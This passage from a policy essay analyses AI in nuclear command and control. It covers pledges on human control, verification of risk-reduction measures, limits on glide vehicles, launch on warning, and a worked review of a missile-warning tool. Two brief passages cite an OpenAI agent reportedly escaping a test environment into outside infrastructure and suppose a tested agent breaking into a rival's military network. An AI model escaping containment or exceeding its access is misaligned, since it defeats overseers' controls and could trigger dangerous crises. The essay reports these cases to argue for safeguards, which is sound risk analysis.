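Their explanations had little to do with whether humans should decide. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that the three Western governments thought the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and Pakistan complained that the text left out AI risks beyond command systems. India then told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India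 Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The vote is therefore a poor guide to each government's view of human control. It shows more clearly that none of the nine nuclear-armed states wants the other members to write the rules. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine also stayed away from a conference of the nuclear ban treaty that ended on December 4, 2026, where the treaty's 75 parties called for human control of nuclear weapons.

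The newest understanding is the vaguest. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a softer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep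 humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

The 2024 statement is a discouraging precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether the United States and China have taken any steps in line with the statement.

### A human can keep every promise and still be misled

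A mistaken launch could happen without breaking any of these pledges. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and estimates a 97 percent chance of an attack. A second program ranks the possible responses. An officer reads both results to the president, who orders a strike. The president made the decision, but all the information behind it came from software. Even the 2022 wording might allow this, since "involvement" could mean that a technician watched the software run.

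*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states broadly agree on human control but have not said which actions it covers. Meanwhile, militaries are adopting AI tools. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Kimball).

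Many proposals would restrict what the software can connect to or do. Kimball wants governments to keep AI in early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, and to keep AI out of decisions about nuclear targets. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls for layered "firebreaks" that stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their job. It cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and got into outside infrastructure as evidence that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough.

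These barriers are worth having, because they would stop software from sending an order or tampering with the systems that do. They would not stop a false alarm that a trusting officer passes on by telephone. For that, a government needs rules about the information itself:

- Independent confirmation. At least one sensor's report must reach the officers without passing through the shared software. This requires a second set of processing equipment and people who can read its output.
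- Recorded uncertainty. The president should hear what each sensor reports separately, what it could not yet have detected, and whether any officer disagrees. "The satellites report a launch, and the radar will not be able to see it for eight minutes" is far more useful than one combined score.
- Tests on unfamiliar weapons. If software has not recognized missile types that its developers withheld from its training, officers should not count its output as confirmation of an attack by a new weapon.
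- A right to delay. Officers may hold an alarm until the second sensor has had a chance to report, and a president who does not answer has not ordered anything.

The right to delay is the hardest to accept, because using it could mean losing silo missiles. Yet France, the United Kingdom and the United States already committed in a 2022 paper to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information". An American president with less than ten minutes to launch the Minuteman missiles before they are destroyed would have little time to do so.

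Stricter rules need not cover every use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but argues that critical decisions must involve human judgment. A program that predicts pump failures does not need the same review as one that reports missiles, provided it cannot access the warning network, because a wrong prediction would waste only a few hours of a mechanic's time.

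Inside one country, auditors with security clearances could check all four rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends independent audits and regular reports by the military on its AI tools, and Kimball proposes that an international group of government experts discuss such reports. The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* considers a treaty on nuclear command unlikely and suggests a non-binding code instead, like the Hague code on missiles.

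A rival's software is harder to check because governments keep the code secret and an engineer can change it the day after an inspection. A state could let foreign observers watch a test in which it feeds false tracks into its warning system, but they could not know whether the same version of the software would run in a crisis. Each side can still learn from reports and codes of conduct what the other considers safe, but these don't prove that the other's systems meet that standard.

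### What rivals could agree on

Measures aimed at weapons and procedures are often easier to check than measures aimed at software. Their costs vary widely.

| Measure | Cost to deterrence | Who objects | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notification | Almost none; it reveals test plans | China has declined nuclear talks | Yes, satellites detect unannounced launches |
| Hotlines | Almost none, unless officers treat a denial as proof | No consensus yet among the five NPT nuclear powers | Test calls show that the line works, but not that anyone will answer |
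| US–China channel for AI incidents | Little; it may expose weak software | No public objection | No |
| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Expensive, and makes nuclear weapons easier to single out | The Pentagon plans closer integration | Separate bases, yes; separate data links, hardly |
| Limits on glide vehicles | Weakens retaliation against a country with missile defenses | Probably Russia and China | Flight tests, yes; deployed weapons only with inspections |
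| An end to launch on warning | Silo missiles can no longer escape an attack | Defenders of the current US posture | A change of policy, no; missiles without warheads, yes |

Launch notification offers the most protection for the effort it takes. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. India and Pakistan have their own agreement. The notice has to reach the radar operators, which did not happen when Norway launched a research rocket in 1995. An attacker could disguise a strike as an announced test, so officers should still check that the missile follows the announced path.

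The United States has proposed a five-power version that would add China, Britain and France, along with a system for communicating in a nuclear crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither idea has won consensus. Russia says it still supports notification and crisis communication with the United States. China argues that its arsenal is too small for it to join nuclear talks, and it reportedly gave Washington little warning of its submarine missile test in July 2026. Having a small arsenal makes sense as a reason to stay out of a treaty that caps warheads, but it is a weak reason to withhold launch notices, because a single unexplained missile can cause an alarm even if the country that launched it has few others.

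In 1987, the Reagan administration set up the State Department center that handles such notices. A House bill would write the center into law. This modest step would make the center harder for a future administration to close.

A leader's denial over a hotline doesn't show whether an attack is under way, because a leader would deny it either way. A call helps when the other side can offer information that the listener can check, such as the planned path of a stray rocket, or when the caller needs to admit an accident. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

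The channel for AI incidents is newer. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced it, together with a bilateral AI dialogue, after a summit with China. The channel could matter for nuclear risk if an AI agent that one country was testing broke into the other's military network. The victim might mistake this for the start of an attack on its command links, and a prompt admission from the country testing the agent would give it a reason to wait. The admission would be more believable if it came with the agent's logs and instructions for shutting it down. To work within minutes, the channel would have to connect to the officers who watch nuclear warning systems, and the governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident.

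Separating nuclear from conventional forces would remove a more basic source of confusion. If China kept nuclear DF-26 missiles at different bases from conventional ones, American forces could avoid hitting the nuclear ones by mistake, but they would also know which bases to hit on purpose. China may therefore find the present mixture useful. Separating the nuclear and conventional roles of American warning satellites would raise a similar problem, since an enemy may hesitate to blind a satellite that also watches for nuclear attack. Giving up this kind of protection is much easier for a country with a secure second strike than for one that depends on hiding its launchers.

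### How to limit glide vehicles

New START counted Russia's Avangard gliders, because they ride on intercontinental missiles. Since the treaty expired, no agreement limits American or Russian gliders of any range, and none ever covered China's.

A total ban on intercontinental gliders would give up their ability to get a retaliatory strike past missile defenses. A low cap would keep most of that benefit. Fifty gliders could destroy at most 50 of the 400 American silo missiles, but a defender would still have to worry about all 50 in retaliation. Russia and China would probably refuse even a cap while the United States is building Golden Dome, unless Washington limited its interceptors in return.

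Governments can monitor one another's flight tests because satellites detect the launch and often the hot glide. Counting deployed gliders is harder because a glider inside a silo looks like any other missile from above, so inspectors would have to check on site.

Limiting gliders alone would also leave countries free to use an older method, firing a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which might reduce the president's decision time at Minot nearly as much. An agreement should therefore also ban long-range tests of depressed trajectories. Radars and satellites can measure the path of a test, and few militaries would want to rely on a trajectory they had never tested.

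### Would ending launch on warning invite an attack?

Defenders of launch on warning say dropping it would encourage an attack on the silos, because the attacker would no longer risk wasting its warheads on empty ones.

The risk is real, but an attack on the silos would not disarm the United States. In the earlier example with two warheads per silo, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the attacker would use 800 warheads to destroy about 384 single-warhead missiles, and would still face the submarines. If half of the 981 warheads that American submarine missiles carried in 2022 were at sea, about 490 would survive, not counting bombers or remaining silo missiles.

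The silos would absorb 800 of the attacker's warheads whether or not their missiles could launch early. People often cite this as a reason to keep the silos, and it is an equally good reason not to rush to launch the missiles.

A better objection is that somebody might someday learn to track submarines or cut the links that carry their orders, which would make the silo missiles much more valuable. But the large satellite and drone networks that tracking seems to require would take years to build and be hard to hide. The United States could keep its warning sensors, drop launch on warning from its plans, and reconsider if such a network appeared.

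The submarine argument is much weaker for China, whose silos are exposed and whose single submarine on patrol is noisy. A joint promise to give up launch on warning would therefore be a bigger concession for China than for the United States.

Nobody could verify such a promise by looking at a silo, because the same missile can launch before or after an attack. An attacker that cannot be sure of the promise still has to fear an early launch, so the promise does little to weaken deterrence, but it also gives little reassurance. Most of the benefit comes from changing how the country making the promise prepares, because a president whose plans and drills begin after the first explosion is less likely to start a war over a false alarm.

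Removing warheads from missiles would be easier for outsiders to confirm than changing the plans. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that urges countries to take weapons off high alert, according to News India Times. But if the warheads had been removed, both sides might rush to put them back in a crisis, and each might mistake the other's haste for preparation to attack. Changing the plans while leaving the missiles ready avoids that race, so it looks like the better first step for the United States.

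### A worked review: an AI tool that saves three minutes

Suppose a company offers the United States a missile-warning tool that combines satellite and radar data. Officers currently need four minutes to assess the data and report to the president, but with the tool they would need only one. For an ordinary warhead aimed at Minot, the president would have 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. For a glide vehicle, confirmation would arrive one minute before the last moment an order could be useful, instead of two minutes after it.

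The tool processes both sensors' data together, so an error in one can spread to the other. The tool is worth using only if its benefits outweigh this risk.

One way to answer is to count the most dangerous false alarms, which are those that both sensors seem to confirm and that officers can't resolve in time. Assume, as before, that an independent radar wrongly agrees with 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms. If the tool passes on a share s of the satellites' errors to the radar assessment, the two will agree on this share of false alarms:

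s + (1 − s)/100

If s is a tenth, that comes to 10.9 percent, or about 11 times as many false confirmations as before.

The extra minutes lower the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the president must decide. By Barrett and colleagues' formula, three more minutes divide that chance by e^(3/y), where y is the average number of minutes needed to resolve an alarm. This factor doesn't depend on how much time the president originally had, so it is the same for an ordinary warhead as for a faster one, as long as there was some time to begin with.

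| Average time to resolve an alarm | Reduction in unresolved alarms | Largest share of errors the sensors can share before the tool does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20-fold | 19% |
| 2 minutes | 4.5-fold | 3.5% |
| 4 minutes | 2.1-fold | 1.1% |
| 8 minutes | 1.5-fold | 0.5% |

With a two-minute average and a tenth of the errors shared, the tool causes 11 times as many false confirmations, but the share left unresolved falls by a factor of 4.5, so the president would face about 2.4 times as many dangerous false alarms as before. The lower rows are probably more realistic, because a false alarm that two sensors seem to confirm should take longer than average to disprove.

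An alarm labeled "confirmed by two sensors" would also be less reliable. In the earlier crisis example, when the sensors shared a tenth of their errors, the chance that such an alarm was real fell from 99.7 to 97 percent, so a launch based on it would be about ten times as likely to be a mistake. The president couldn't tell this from the screen and would know only if somebody explained it.

Before approving the tool, a reviewer should ask for this evidence:

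| Evidence | Reason to approve | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 300 false tracks fed into the satellite data alone | The radar assessment agrees with no more than 7 | It agrees with 8 or more |
| Missile types withheld from training | The tool recognizes them nearly as often as familiar ones | Detection drops sharply, or confidence stays high when the tool is wrong |
| Warning officers' judgments with and without the tool | They accept no more false alarms and still recognize attacks | They follow the tool when the separate sensor data contradict it |
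| Attempts by an independent team to fool the tool | One false signal cannot make both sensors report an attack | It can |
| A sudden shutdown during an exercise | Officers return to the separate displays and finish in four minutes | They can no longer judge the raw data |
| The new launch procedure | It gives the three minutes to the president | It moves the deadline forward or cuts the number of officers |

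The limit of 7 in the first row comes from the two-minute case, where the tool starts to do harm once the sensors agree on about 4.5 percent of false alarms. A tool that kept the original rate of 1 percent would produce about 3 agreements in 300 trials and would pass nearly every time. If a tool produces no more than 7 agreements, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 4.5 percent. If alarms take four minutes to resolve, the same confidence requires about 1,000 trials. The tracks have to resemble real false alarms, and the developer should not see them in advance. Every major software update requires repeating the test.

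A tool could pass the test and still be unsafe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* counts more than 200 components in the American nuclear command system, and a change in one can affect others that the test left out. Shanahan argues that no existing model or simulation can reproduce the whole system in a real crisis, and that the case for precaution is stronger here than in most other areas. The developer should therefore have to show that the tool is safe, and a reviewer should reject it if any of the evidence in the table is missing.

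On the facts given, the reviewer should reject the tool, because nobody has shown that the shared errors are rare enough. The company could submit a version that assesses each sensor separately and only arranges the results on one screen. If this version saved two minutes instead of three, then with a two-minute average and no shared errors, it would reduce the number of dangerous false alarms by 63 percent.
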